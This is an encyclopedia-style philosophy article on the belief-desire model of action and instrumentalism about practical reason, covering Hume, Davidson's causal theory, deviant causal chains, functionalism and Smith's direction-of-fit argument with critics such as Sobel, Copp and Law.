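# The belief-desire model of agency and the instrumentalist view of practical reason

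## Explaining an action by what the agent believes and wants

The belief-desire model of agency is a philosophical account of what it is to act for a reason. Its defenders explain an intentional action by citing the person's desire for some end and belief that the action serves that end. Philosophers often discuss the model alongside the instrumentalist view of practical reason, on which people can use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what they should ultimately want.

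A woman walks to the café on the corner because she wants coffee and believes that the café sells it. Coffee is her end, and walking to the café is her means. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief. If she wanted coffee but thought the café sold only tea, the walk would make no sense as a way of getting coffee. If she knew the whole menu but wanted nothing on it, that knowledge would not lead her to walk there. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, starts with a similar case, in which a person knows that she is out of milk. That knowledge alone does not get her to the store, and the natural first suggestion is to add a desire for milk.

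In this model, a "means" can be an action that the agent believes will constitute her end, as well as one she believes will cause it. Pigden points out in *A Niggle at Nagel* that a person who wants a good time tonight may go to the movies, and that going to the movies constitutes the good time more than it causes it. Likewise, the woman who wants a break from work may walk to the café because the walk is the break.

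People also want several things at once. Suppose it is raining and the woman wants to stay dry. On the account in Sinhababu (2009), *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, each desire, paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, motivates her to act. This motivation is stronger when the desire is stronger or when she thinks the action is more likely to succeed. She tries to do whatever she is most motivated to do, so she may stay at her desk even though she wants coffee and correctly believes she can get it at the café. The model primarily explains the actions people do perform, and does not imply that every desire produces an action.

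### What moved her and what justified her

Suppose the café closed down last week and the woman has not heard. Her desire for coffee and her belief about the café still explain why she set out. But there was no coffee to get, so nothing about the café counted in favour of going there. Philosophers therefore distinguish two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is what moved the agent to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone.

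Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, uses the example of a man jumping into a canal to show that motivating and normative reasons can each occur without the other. If the man jumps because of a mistaken belief, he has a motivating reason but only thinks he has a normative one. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he also has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), the philosopher Michael Smith describes someone who wants to buy a Picasso and is standing in front of one without knowing it. This person has a reason to buy that painting but feels no inclination to do so.

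A normative reason for an action is different from what makes the action reasonable. The woman who walks to the closed café has done nothing foolish. Gibbons makes this point against the Picasso case: given what Picassos cost, buying one in which one has no interest would be plainly irrational, even if it later turned out to be what one wanted. He ties reasonableness to the agent's own perspective and doubts that he understands Smith's distinction at all. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish three questions about an action, whose answers can differ: what produced it, whether anything really favoured it, and whether it was sensible given the information the agent had.

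If someone asks the woman on the pavement what moved her, she will probably mention the café and its coffee rather than her own psychology. Some philosophers therefore hold that a motivating reason is a consideration the agent has in view when she deliberates, not a mental state. Smith, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), keeps both the consideration and the mental states. On his view, the consideration is in the foreground of her thinking, while the desire and belief are in the background and cause her action. He treats the background states as more basic, partly because creatures that do not deliberate have them too.

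Smith therefore counts as an agent every being whose behaviour is complex enough to need explaining by desires and beliefs about means. This includes human infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects. He suggests that an innate drive that connects with perception and the motor system is presumably desire and belief in their most primitive form. These animals have motivating reasons but, in his view, no normative reasons, because they cannot even think that failing to do something would leave them open to criticism.

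### Wanting for its own sake, and wanting in the thin sense

The woman wants to walk to the café only because the coffee is there. Her desire to walk is instrumental, meaning that she wants to walk as a means to something else. She may want the coffee in order to stay awake, and want to stay awake in order to finish a report. The series seems to stop somewhere, at something she wants for itself, which philosophers call the object of an intrinsic desire. She may also want the coffee both intrinsically, for its taste, and instrumentally, for its caffeine. Where the series stops can depend on where one starts looking, since, as Pigden notes, the starting point of one piece of deliberation may be the result of another. Someone may want a good time tonight, for example, because it might lift a low mood.

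Thomas Nagel draws a related distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He calls a desire motivated if the agent arrives at it by decision or deliberation, and unmotivated if it simply assails her, as hunger does. "Motivated" describes how the agent came by a desire, whereas "instrumental" describes what the desire is for, so the terms are not synonyms, even though deliberation often consists in working out means. Nagel thinks that some desires are motivated without being derived from any earlier desire, which would be impossible to state if the two terms were merged.

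In everyday English, "desire" suggests a felt pull or appetite, and people do many things they have no desire to do in that narrow sense, such as keeping a dentist appointment. The essay *Moral Motivation* adds cases in which a person wants to do something but holds back because they judge that it would be unjust or unwise. It concludes that if "desire" has its ordinary meaning, it is obviously false that all intentional action stems from desire.

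Philosophers of action mostly use the word "desire" more broadly. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes a technical usage in which a desire is any mental state that motivates. Donald Davidson's term "pro-attitude", which covers wanting, valuing, feeling obliged and the like, is similarly broad. Philippa Foot, in a passage Pigden quotes, identified the thinnest use, in which to ascribe a desire is to indicate "a motivational direction and nothing more". In this sense the woman at the dentist wants to be there, because she went on purpose.

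Sinhababu describes desire as doing more than motivating action. In his account, a desire also brings pleasure when its object seems more likely and displeasure when it seems less likely, and it draws the agent's attention to things associated with the object. Vividly imagining the object strengthens the desire. He counts aversions as desires too, though they involve different feelings. Someone anxious not to miss a flight feels dread and then relief, while someone looking forward to a meal feels disappointment or delight.

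The claim that nobody acts intentionally without a desire is close to a truism if "desire" means whatever state moves people when combined with a belief about means. If "desire" has Sinhababu's richer meaning, the claim is about human psychology and could be false. Critics have long complained that the claim seems certain only in the first sense and is interesting only in the second.

### Three separate claims

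According to Gibbons, a desire might be necessary to cause an intentional action, to provide a reason for it, or to make it reasonable. A philosopher can hold that desire plays one of these roles but not the others. Even so, three claims about desire and action regularly share one name. *Humean Moral Motivation*, which defends the second of these claims, remarks that people often call it by the name of the first.

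**The belief-desire model** is the view that an intentional action is explained by a desire for some end and a belief that the action serves or constitutes it. On this view, beliefs and desires are different sorts of state that combine through their content to explain what a person does. For example, a woman goes to a café because she wants coffee and believes the café will provide it. Stronger versions, such as Sinhababu's "Desire-Belief Theory of Action", add that desire is necessary for action and that no mental states are necessary besides a desire and a belief about means. That leaves no essential role for a separate state of having decided. Because the model concerns the form of an explanation, it does not by itself settle where the desire came from or whether it was sensible to have.

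**The Humean theory of motivation**, named after David Hume, is the claim that every motivating reason includes a desire. Let φ be an action, such as walking to the café, and ψ an end, such as drinking coffee. In Smith's formal version, which Gibbons reports, a state of the agent is a motivating reason for her to φ if and only if, for some ψ, it consists of a desire to ψ and a suitably related belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. The "only if" rules out a belief that motivates action without a desire. The theory therefore assumes that only desires set goals, though beliefs may guide how the agent pursues them.

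Sinhababu distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the theory. On the weaker version, a desire must be present whenever someone acts. The stronger version adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if some desire is already among its premises, a principle he calls "Desire Out? Desire In!". Every desire that reasoning produces then traces back to one the agent already had. Smith accepts only the weaker version. Sinhababu defends the stronger one, but only as a truth about human beings, whereas some Humeans take the theory to hold of every possible agent.

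Nagel's position falls between these claims, since he accepts the belief-desire form for every intentional action but rejects the Humean theory of where motivation comes from. He grants that a desire underlies every intentional action, so he can accept an explanation of the walk to the café that mentions a desire for coffee. But he denies that every desire rests on a further one. In the passage that Pigden quotes, Nagel says that if the thought of her future happiness moves someone to act now, we may rightly credit her with a desire for that happiness because the thought moved her, and the desire need not have helped it to.

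**Instrumentalism** is the claim that practical reason concerns only how to serve the ends an agent already has, and cannot assess ultimate ends. It is a claim about criticism and justification, while the other two concern explanation. An instrumentalist can still criticize the woman for being wrong about the café, for failing to take a step she knows is necessary for getting coffee, or even for pursuing coffee today if it will ruin the night's sleep she wants more. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe this last, wider version, in which reason coordinates all of a person's ends and can give one less priority for the sake of others. But reason cannot appeal to a standard independent of all those ends. Instrumentalism thus assumes that instrumental desires are justified by intrinsic ones, and that intrinsic desires can be assessed, at most, against one another.

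Because "reason" is ambiguous, it is easy to move from the Humean theory to instrumentalism without noticing. In *Humean Instrumentalism and the Motivational Capacity of Reason*, Yarnell (2002) defines his target as the view that all of a person's reasons for action ultimately rest on desires she already has. This view would be close to the Humean theory if "reasons" meant motivating reasons, but Yarnell means the reasons that determine which actions are rational.

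Smith is the clearest example of someone who accepts the belief-desire model but rejects instrumentalism. In his 2024 article he still identifies motivating reasons with pairs of intrinsic desires and beliefs about means, as the Humean theory requires. But he also holds that intrinsic desires are open to reasoned criticism, and not only for failing to cohere with one another. No instrumentalist could accept his view that agents can be criticised for lacking certain intrinsic desires, in particular the desire not to interfere with anyone's pursuit of their own ends.

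His 1988 paper helps explain why this is not a contradiction. Suppose the woman, now in a café that is open, notices that a man by the door is cold and believes that she could help by closing it. One kind of rationalist thinks that in a fully rational person those beliefs would produce a desire to close the door, without any earlier desire behind it. Another kind thinks that reason requires everyone to want other people's desires satisfied, and that she works out from this standing desire, by ordinary means-end reasoning, that she should get up. An instrumentalist thinks that she has reason to get up only if doing so serves something she happens to care about, and that she is not irrational if she has no such end. The second rationalist and the instrumentalist can give the same explanation of her closing the door, from desire and belief, but they disagree about whether she would have been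 irrational to lack the desire.

Conversely, one can accept the instrumentalist view without accepting the belief-desire model. The dissertation *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* (1988) defends an instrumental view of practical reason against the charge that it presupposes that a desire is among the causes of every action. One could hold, for instance, that a belief alone sometimes moves people to act, and still say that what they do is rational only so far as it serves their ends.

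*Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, another dissertation, argues that the claims are not separable, because belief-desire psychology is itself an expression of instrumentalism and "stands or falls" with it. On that view, anyone who sorts a mind into beliefs and desires has already decided which transitions of thought count as reasoning. Smith's combination of views appears consistent, however, so those who see a hidden dependence need to say exactly where it lies.

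## How belief and desire became the standard explanation of action

Philosophers usually trace the belief-desire model to a few pages of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Moralists before him had described a struggle between reason and passion, which a virtuous person settles in favour of reason. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that there is no such struggle, because reason alone can never move anyone to act or oppose a passion in directing the will. By "passion" he means desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief.

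### Hume on reason and passion

Hume recognises only two kinds of reasoning and argues that neither produces action by itself. Demonstrative reasoning, such as arithmetic, concerns relations among ideas. The other kind draws on experience and gives us beliefs about causes and effects. A merchant who adds up his accounts with someone cares about the total only because he wants to know how much will pay the debt. Arithmetic affects what he does by improving his beliefs about causes and effects.

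In Hume's account, causal reasoning moves a person to act only through a desire or aversion she already has. She is drawn to an object when she expects pleasure from it and repelled when she expects pain, and she comes to feel the same way about whatever she finds to be causally connected with it. The woman who likes coffee finds the walk to the café attractive once experience has taught her that the walk leads to coffee. If she were indifferent to both the walk and the coffee, the connection between them would not matter to her. Her liking for coffee produces the impulse, which her reasoning then directs towards the café.

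Hume infers from this that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only a contrary impulse, he argues, can hold back an impulse to act. If reason could supply such a contrary impulse, it could also produce an action on its own, which he has just denied. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that reason cannot contradict a passion, because a passion cannot be true or false. A belief represents something, and it is true or false depending on whether it agrees with what it represents. Hume calls a passion an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything else. He claims that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement, but he thinks the fault then lies in the judgement.

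This argument is much weaker than the one about the two kinds of reasoning. People are usually angry at someone about something, and a desire for coffee is about coffee, whereas being tall is not about anything.

An obvious objection to this picture is that people seem to feel reason pulling against desire. When someone drags herself out of bed to finish a report, it feels to her as though her judgement has beaten her inclinations. Hume replies that she is confusing reason with a calm passion. Some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, often cause little disturbance in the mind. Reasoning also causes little disturbance, so people mistake one for the other. Hume takes what we call strength of mind to be the victory of calm passions over violent ones.

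Hume's appeal to calm passions makes his theory hard to test by introspection. He says we know these passions more by their effects than by how they feel. If someone reports that she acted on her judgement alone, he can always suppose that a calm passion was at work. He needs his argument about the two kinds of reasoning to justify this, so he cannot also use calm passions as evidence for it.

### Was Hume a Humean?

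Scholars disagree about whether Hume held the views that now carry his name. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume was not an instrumentalist, because he did not believe in practical reasoning of any kind. Suppose you want a persimmon and realize there is one on top of the refrigerator. An instrumentalist thinks it would be irrational not to want to fetch it if you have no competing desires. On Millgram's reading, Hume thinks only that people's desires tend to follow their beliefs about means. Reason provides information but has no authority over how the passions respond, so someone who learns that the persimmon is unripe and still wants to eat it has made no mistake.

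Defenders of the instrumentalist reading point out that Hume says only that reason "alone" is powerless, which seems to leave room for reasoning that starts from a desire. Millgram answers that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so if desires were simply the premises of practical reasoning, needing them would not show that reason alone is powerless.

Millgram also asks why Hume accepted his own premises, since anyone who believes in practical reasoning would say that it is a third kind of reasoning. He answers that Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. On this view, believing in a golden mountain differs from imagining one only in being more vivid. Wanting a golden mountain has no place on this scale, because more evidence makes a belief more vivid without turning it into a desire, and a desire that fades does not become a belief.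 Hume could therefore separate desires from beliefs only by denying that desires represent anything. Millgram notes that Hume retracted the claim about vividness in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and that these arguments do not reappear in his later book on morals.

Others doubt this sceptical reading of Hume. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, thinks the sceptical view is not worth taking seriously and doubts that Hume took it seriously. *Hume and practical reason* objects that the sceptical reading starts from Kantian assumptions about what practical reason has to do. It argues instead that Hume finds practical reason in the way people discuss and evaluate character traits and moral values with one another. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, also distinguishes a "virtue-theoretic" trend in the literature from work that draws a general account of reasons for acting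 from Hume.

Millgram makes a good case that these pages of the *Treatise* do not defend instrumentalism, but he treats instrumentalism and the Humean theory of motivation as a single view. He cites Michael Smith as a defender of it, although Smith accepts only the theory of motivation. It seems fairly safe to attribute that theory to Hume, since he thinks that no judgement leads to action without a passion. But his modern followers think that desires have contents, so they cannot simply borrow his argument that passions represent nothing.

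### The view that reasons are not causes

Hume took it for granted that passions cause actions. According to Alvarez in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013), most philosophers long did the same. Since Descartes at least, they had understood voluntary action as a bodily movement caused by a mental event. By the 1950s, however, many English-speaking philosophers had come to think this was confused. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". They thought this sentence explains Gilbert's kneeling without citing his decision as its cause.

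Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, traces one source of this consensus to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Blue and Brown Books*, which circulated from the mid-1930s. Wittgenstein thought that we discover causes by induction, by observing what regularly follows what. But Gilbert can say why he is kneeling without observing his own past behaviour.

The best-known argument for the consensus is the logical connection argument, which A. I. Melden gave in *Free Action* (1961). A cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as a spark is from an explosion, since it makes sense to suppose that either happened without the other. But Melden thought that a reason for an action is not logically distinct from the action. For example, when we learn that a driver raising his arm intends to signal a turn, we learn that he is signalling, not that a separate event came before the movement of his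 arm. The explanation works by describing the action more fully and placing it among the rules and practices of driving. If so, his reason cannot be the cause of his action.

### The light switch and the prowler

Davidson came to the subject from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice that Frank Ramsey began in the 1920s. Lepore and Ludwig report in *Davidson* that he turned against the consensus while reading a student's dissertation on action. The result was "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which he presented to the American Philosophical Association in 1963.

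In the paper's main example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason, that he wanted to turn on the light, explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two are the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under some of its descriptions.

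Davidson builds this into his definition of a **primary reason**. A primary reason for an action, under a given description, consists of two things:

- a pro-attitude towards actions that have a certain property
- a belief that this action, under that description, has the property.

A man who flips a switch to turn on the light has a pro-attitude towards actions that turn on the light, and he believes that flipping the switch is one. Flipping it may also alert prowlers, but he has no such attitude towards doing that. A pro-attitude need not involve thinking that the action is worthwhile. A man might want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worthwhile.

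The pro-attitude is always towards a kind of action. The man could have turned on the light in countless ways, with either hand and at any of several moments, and any of them would have satisfied him. This matters because, as Hunter (2015) explains in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, nobody can have a desire about a particular event until it occurs, so such a desire would come too late to cause it.

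Davidson's opponents could agree with him so far, and say that the belief and the pro-attitude make sense of the action by showing what the agent saw in it. Davidson also claims that the primary reason causes the action, and he argues for this by asking what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Suppose that a man poisons Charles, who is in pain. He wants to spare Charles the pain, and he also wants Charles out of the way. Each desire, paired with the belief that the poison will kill Charles, would make sense of what he does, but he may have acted on only one of them. Davidson thinks that the reason he acted on is the one that caused the action, and that anyone who denies this needs another way to explain the difference between having a reason while acting and acting because of it.

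He also answers the logical connection argument by arguing that causal relations hold between events however we describe them, while logical relations hold between descriptions. If A caused B, we can correctly describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Similarly, calling an injury a burn mentions its cause, but the injury and the fire are still separate events. So even if "signalling" describes the driver's action partly in terms of his reason, the reason may still have caused his arm to go up.

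Davidson deals with the worry about induction in much the same way. We can be sure that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. It is enough that some law, perhaps one from physics, covers the two events under some description. If Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5 and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13, we wouldn't expect a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13, but the hurricane still caused the catastrophe. Likewise, reasons can cause actions even if there are no strict laws about reasons and actions.

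These replies succeed, I think it is fair to say on their behalf, in showing that reasons *could* be causes.

 Whether they actually are causes depends on the argument from "because".

### Explaining actions by their goals

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that Davidson supports his causal thesis mainly by pointing to the lack of any real alternative. Davidson's argument is therefore only as good as his case against the alternatives, the most developed of which is teleological. On this view, we explain an action by saying what the agent was aiming at, and aiming at something does not consist in having the right causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking across a table. The spider directs its legs to get to the other side, and we can explain the legs' movements by that purpose.

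A teleologist can say that the poisoner acted in order to spare Charles pain if that was the goal towards which he directed his behaviour. An agent's goal often affects what he would do if circumstances changed. If the poisoner had learned of a painless cure, he would have put the poison away, whereas a man who wanted Charles gone would have carried on. The causalist will ask what makes this true, and will suggest that it is the causal influence of the poisoner's desire to spare Charles pain. The teleologist can reply that his having that goal makes it true, and that nothing more basic explains what it is to have a goal. Each side then treats its own kind of explanation as fundamental, though the causalist's has the advantage of being familiar from the rest of nature.

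Alvarez finds a different gap in the argument. Even if the "because" is causal, reasons may still be considerations the agent has in view rather than mental states. Someone who waters her plants at dusk can explain this by saying that water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine, or that she did it "in order to save water", without mentioning her own mind. In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez concedes that cases of error look different. If the gardener is wrong about evaporation, we have to say that she watered at dusk because she *believed* water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. A defender of the belief-desire model can reply that she would have done the same whether or not she was right, which suggests that her belief matters in both cases.

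The argument from "because" shows that a reason can make an action look sensible without explaining it, but it does not prove that mental causes supply what is missing. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004), a dissertation, concludes that the argument fails. Most philosophers of action nevertheless accepted Davidson's view, which Lepore and Ludwig say quickly became orthodoxy.

### Deviant causal chains

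Davidson himself found the most stubborn problem for the causal theory. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. They gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

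In another example, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. Here the gunman does fire intentionally, and events depart from his plan only afterwards. David Armstrong proposed a natural repair: require that events roughly follow the agent's plan. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, so under this requirement he did not kill his victim intentionally.

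Requiring events to match the agent's plan handles the case of the pigs fairly well, although it leaves open how rough the match can be. It does not help with the climber. If he had planned to let go, he would have planned to get rid of the weight by loosening his grip, and that is what happens. The problem arises earlier, in how his state of mind causes his hand to open. One could add that the desire and belief must first make him want to loosen his grip. But Davidson points out that we would then have to say how they caused this new desire, and how it caused his hand to open. His nerves could interfere at either step.

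A more promising repair appeals to guidance. When someone lets go of a rope on purpose, she controls the movement as it happens. She can open her hand slowly, or tighten it again if the other man finds a foothold. The nervous climber does not control his hand in this way. In a version of this repair that Speaks describes, continued guidance handles cases like the climber's, and a match with the agent's plan handles cases like the gunman's.

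The climber does seem to lack guidance, but it is hard to define guidance without assuming what we wanted to explain. A mechanism in his arm might adjust his grip to suit his desires without his controlling anything. To exclude this case, we have to say that the desires must guide the movement in the right way. Appealing to control can raise the same difficulty. Shepherd, for example, says that controlled behaviour can serve a motivational state only if that state can play a *non-deviant* causal role.

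Philosophers draw different lessons from this. Tännsjö, in *On deviant causal chains* (2009), argues that no general criterion is necessary. Different kinds of action, such as kicking a ball and holding a rope, may call for different degrees of control. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* (2007), defends Davidson's conclusion that specifying the right sort of causal history is hopeless. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), would stop trying to rescue the causal theory and start from guidance instead. Hunter raises the possibility that the climber fails to act intentionally because he lacks the awareness people normally have of what they are doing, but is puzzled that Davidson never gave this answer.

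Deviant chains show that causation by a suitable desire and belief is not sufficient for intentional action. In his 1963 paper, Davidson claimed only that such causation was necessary, so deviant chains do not refute that claim. But they weaken his position against the teleologists. He had complained that they could not explain the "because" in "he did it because he wanted to". If he can say only that the desire must cause the action in the right way, his own explanation is incomplete too.

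### Beliefs and desires as causal roles

Davidson's paper made it acceptable to treat beliefs and desires as causes of action, but it did not explain what they are. Behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle had tried to define mental states as dispositions to behave. This does not work for a single belief or desire, because each leads to action only in combination with the other and so has no characteristic behaviour of its own.

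Functionalists responded by defining the states together. According to functionalism, a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, which includes what typically produces it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour results. In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), David Lewis compared this to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, and describes what each of them did. His listeners understand what it would take to be X before they know who X is. Lewis proposed to define mental states in the same way, by collecting the platitudes about how beliefs, desires, perceptions and actions affect one another, and defining each state as whatever plays the role they describe. He expected science to discover that brain states play those roles.

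This also solves the problem that Millgram finds in Hume. Believing that there is coffee and wanting there to be coffee can have the same content and still be different states, because they differ in what they do. A functionalist therefore doesn't need to say that desires represent nothing.

Philosophers call the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires **folk psychology**. Jerry Fodor defended it enthusiastically in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He imagines a stranger phoning from Arizona to invite him to lecture. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will take. From those few words, the stranger can predict that Fodor will be at a particular airport days later, which no one could do from physics. Fodor thought that folk psychology succeeds because it is roughly true. He held that believing or wanting something means having an internal symbol with that content, which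 the mind processes in the way characteristic of beliefs or of desires. This is a form of **representationalism**, the view that a belief or desire must involve an internal representation with the right causal role.

Davidson disagreed with much of this. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains, he held a form of **interpretationism**, on which we ascribe beliefs and desires to a person all together, in whatever way makes the best rational sense of what she says and does. He therefore denied that psychology could have strict laws. A man who wants an acorn omelette will generally eat one if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one, but we cannot tell in advance whether another desire will. Fodor replied that geology is a science even though its generalizations have exceptions too. For example, a meandering river erodes its outer bank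 unless it dries up first.

If folk psychology is a theory, it might be false. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that it probably is, and that neuroscience might eventually replace it. But even those who reject his conclusion can use the vocabulary of belief and desire without accepting the Humean theory of motivation. It is a platitude that people sometimes do things because they think them right. Using Lewis's method, we include that platitude in the theory, but the method does not determine whether thinking something right is a belief, a desire, or a state that plays both roles.

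## What makes a state a desire: direction of fit and Smith's argument

To decide whether thinking that something is right is a belief, a desire or both, philosophers need a way to tell beliefs from desires. Many take one from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end of the trip, the two lists may contain the same words. But suppose the man has butter on his list and buys margarine. Anscombe remarks that he would hardly correct this by changing the word on his list to "margarine", because the mistake is in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it.

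Philosophers say that the two lists have opposite **directions of fit**. A belief is like the detective's record. If a woman believes that the café is open and finds it closed, she should change her belief. A desire is like the shopping list. If she wants coffee and has none, that is no reason to stop wanting it, and she may go out and get some. Mark Platts gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). He wrote that beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires".

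Anscombe's own point was narrower. Frost (2012) points out in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that the shopper's list expresses an intention, or an order if his wife wrote it, and that Anscombe does not mention desires. She also says the shopper's mistake is in his performance, and never suggests that the world is at fault when it doesn't match what someone wants. A woman who would quite like to own the café but does nothing about it has not made the shopper's kind of mistake.

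### Smith's argument

Michael Smith turned the metaphor into an argument for the Humean theory of motivation. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argues from three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. The words "among other things" leave room for the belief about means.

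The first premise is the least controversial. When we explain the woman's walk by her reason for it, we state her goal. Davidson and his teleological opponents could both accept this, since they disagree only about whether having a goal consists in having the right causes.

Smith supports the second premise with how people respond when a mental state doesn't match the world. If the woman's goal is to have coffee and she notices that she has none, she has grounds for changing the world, not for dropping the goal. When a belief doesn't match the world, that is grounds for changing the belief. Smith concludes in his 1988 paper that beliefs are "in their nature unsuited to embodying the having of goals".

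The third premise faces a difficulty because the world must also fit hopes and wishes, which are not obviously desires. According to Holton's *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009), Smith does not consider this a deep objection. He is willing to use Davidson's term "pro-attitude" for all such states and restate the Humean theory in terms of it.

Even if all three premises are true, Smith's argument does not decide whether all of a person's desires come from earlier ones. Nagel, writing about motivated desires, denied that they do. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off. Her two beliefs explain her conclusion and make it rational, but it would be odd to call them her motives for it. Smith thinks a belief could explain a new desire in the same way. The belief would not motivate the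 desire, because it would not embody a goal, but a rational person might still form the desire because of it.

### Dispositions or feelings

Smith replaces the metaphor of "must fit" with a claim about **dispositions**, the ways someone tends to react in given circumstances. Let p be any state of affairs, such as the café's being open. A person's belief that p tends to disappear when it looks to her as if p is false. A desire that p tends to persist when this happens, and it disposes her to bring p about. Smith offers this as a rough and partial account of how beliefs and desires differ in functional role.

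Smith denies that every desire has a characteristic feel, contrary to the more traditional view that to desire is to feel something. Hunger perhaps has one, but Holton notes that a hungry person may be distracted, and it is then unclear whether the feeling has gone or she has only stopped noticing it. A desire to finish a report can guide what someone does every morning for weeks, although she feels nothing in particular about the report for most of that time.

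Treating desires as dispositions also makes it easier to understand how people can be wrong about what they want. Suppose the woman insists that she goes to the café only for the coffee, but she stops going as soon as an old friend leaves his job there. We would naturally conclude that she wanted to see him. She did not notice this desire, but it explains why she went to the café and why she stopped when he left.

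Cases with no feeling are harder for Smith. Holton describes Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he can find and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. In Anscombe's example, someone says "I want a pin" and, when given one, says only that his wish is gratified and puts the pin down. Many people would hesitate to say that either of them wants anything. A Humean can reply that the radio man plainly has a goal, and that this is enough for Smith's argument. The reply is fair, but it means that "desire" in the third premise does not quite have its everyday sense.

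Depression raises the opposite difficulty, of desire without motivation. In 2015 Steven Swartzer discussed two patients with clinical depression who reported caring strongly about things they could not get themselves to do. If we take their reports at face value, they had desires that did not dispose them to act. The Humean answer is that being unable to act is different from having no motivation, and that the patients may have had motivation too weak to notice. Swartzer accepts that a Humean could say this, so he does not regard the cases as decisive. But the answer resembles Hume's appeal to calm passions. If people can always have motivation they fail to detect, or be wrong about how strong it is, it is hard to see what report could count against Smith's account of desire.

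### Beliefs that persist and desires that lapse

In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) give several examples of beliefs and desires that do not behave as Smith says. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and remains sure when he sees black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain. Nicole is sure that God exists, although she grants that the existence of evil makes it appear otherwise. Jim will not let any appearance shake his belief that 2 + 2 = 4. These beliefs persist as Smith thinks desires typically do, yet it would be absurd to say that Fred merely wishes for dry weather.

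Some desires behave like beliefs. Sue wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but stops wanting this whenever they start losing. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, adds a more serious case from the economist Amartya Sen. Indian women rated their health more highly than Indian men did, although the women were no healthier. Sen suggests that the women had become content with relatively poor health because they knew health care was less available to them. On Law's reading, they stopped wanting good health care when they saw they would not get it.

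Smith says only that beliefs *tend* to disappear, and Law considers a defence based on this word. Sugar is soluble even if a particular spoonful fails to dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. Likewise, Fred's belief could be disposed to disappear when he sees storm clouds, even though his stubbornness prevents it from doing so. A similar defence applies to desires, since Sue's desire would persist if she did not also like being on the winning side.

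This defence does not cover every case. Law imagines drawing two lines of equal length, checking them with a metre-stick, and then adding the marks that produce the Müller-Lyer illusion, which makes one line look longer. He still believes that the lines are equal, and there is no sign that this belief had a tendency to disappear that something else had to counteract. Sobel and Copp describe an experienced driver who sees apparent puddles on a hot, dry road but has no inclination to think that the road is wet.

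Repairing the account by counting only perceptions that the person takes to be accurate would make it circular, because to take a perception to be accurate is to believe something about it, and Smith was trying to explain what a belief is. Counting only perceptions that she regards as evidence would be circular for the same reason. Sobel and Copp conclude that Smith needs something that removes a belief exactly as a contrary belief would, without being a belief, and they doubt that any such thing exists. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also presents this circularity as a threat to Smith's approach.

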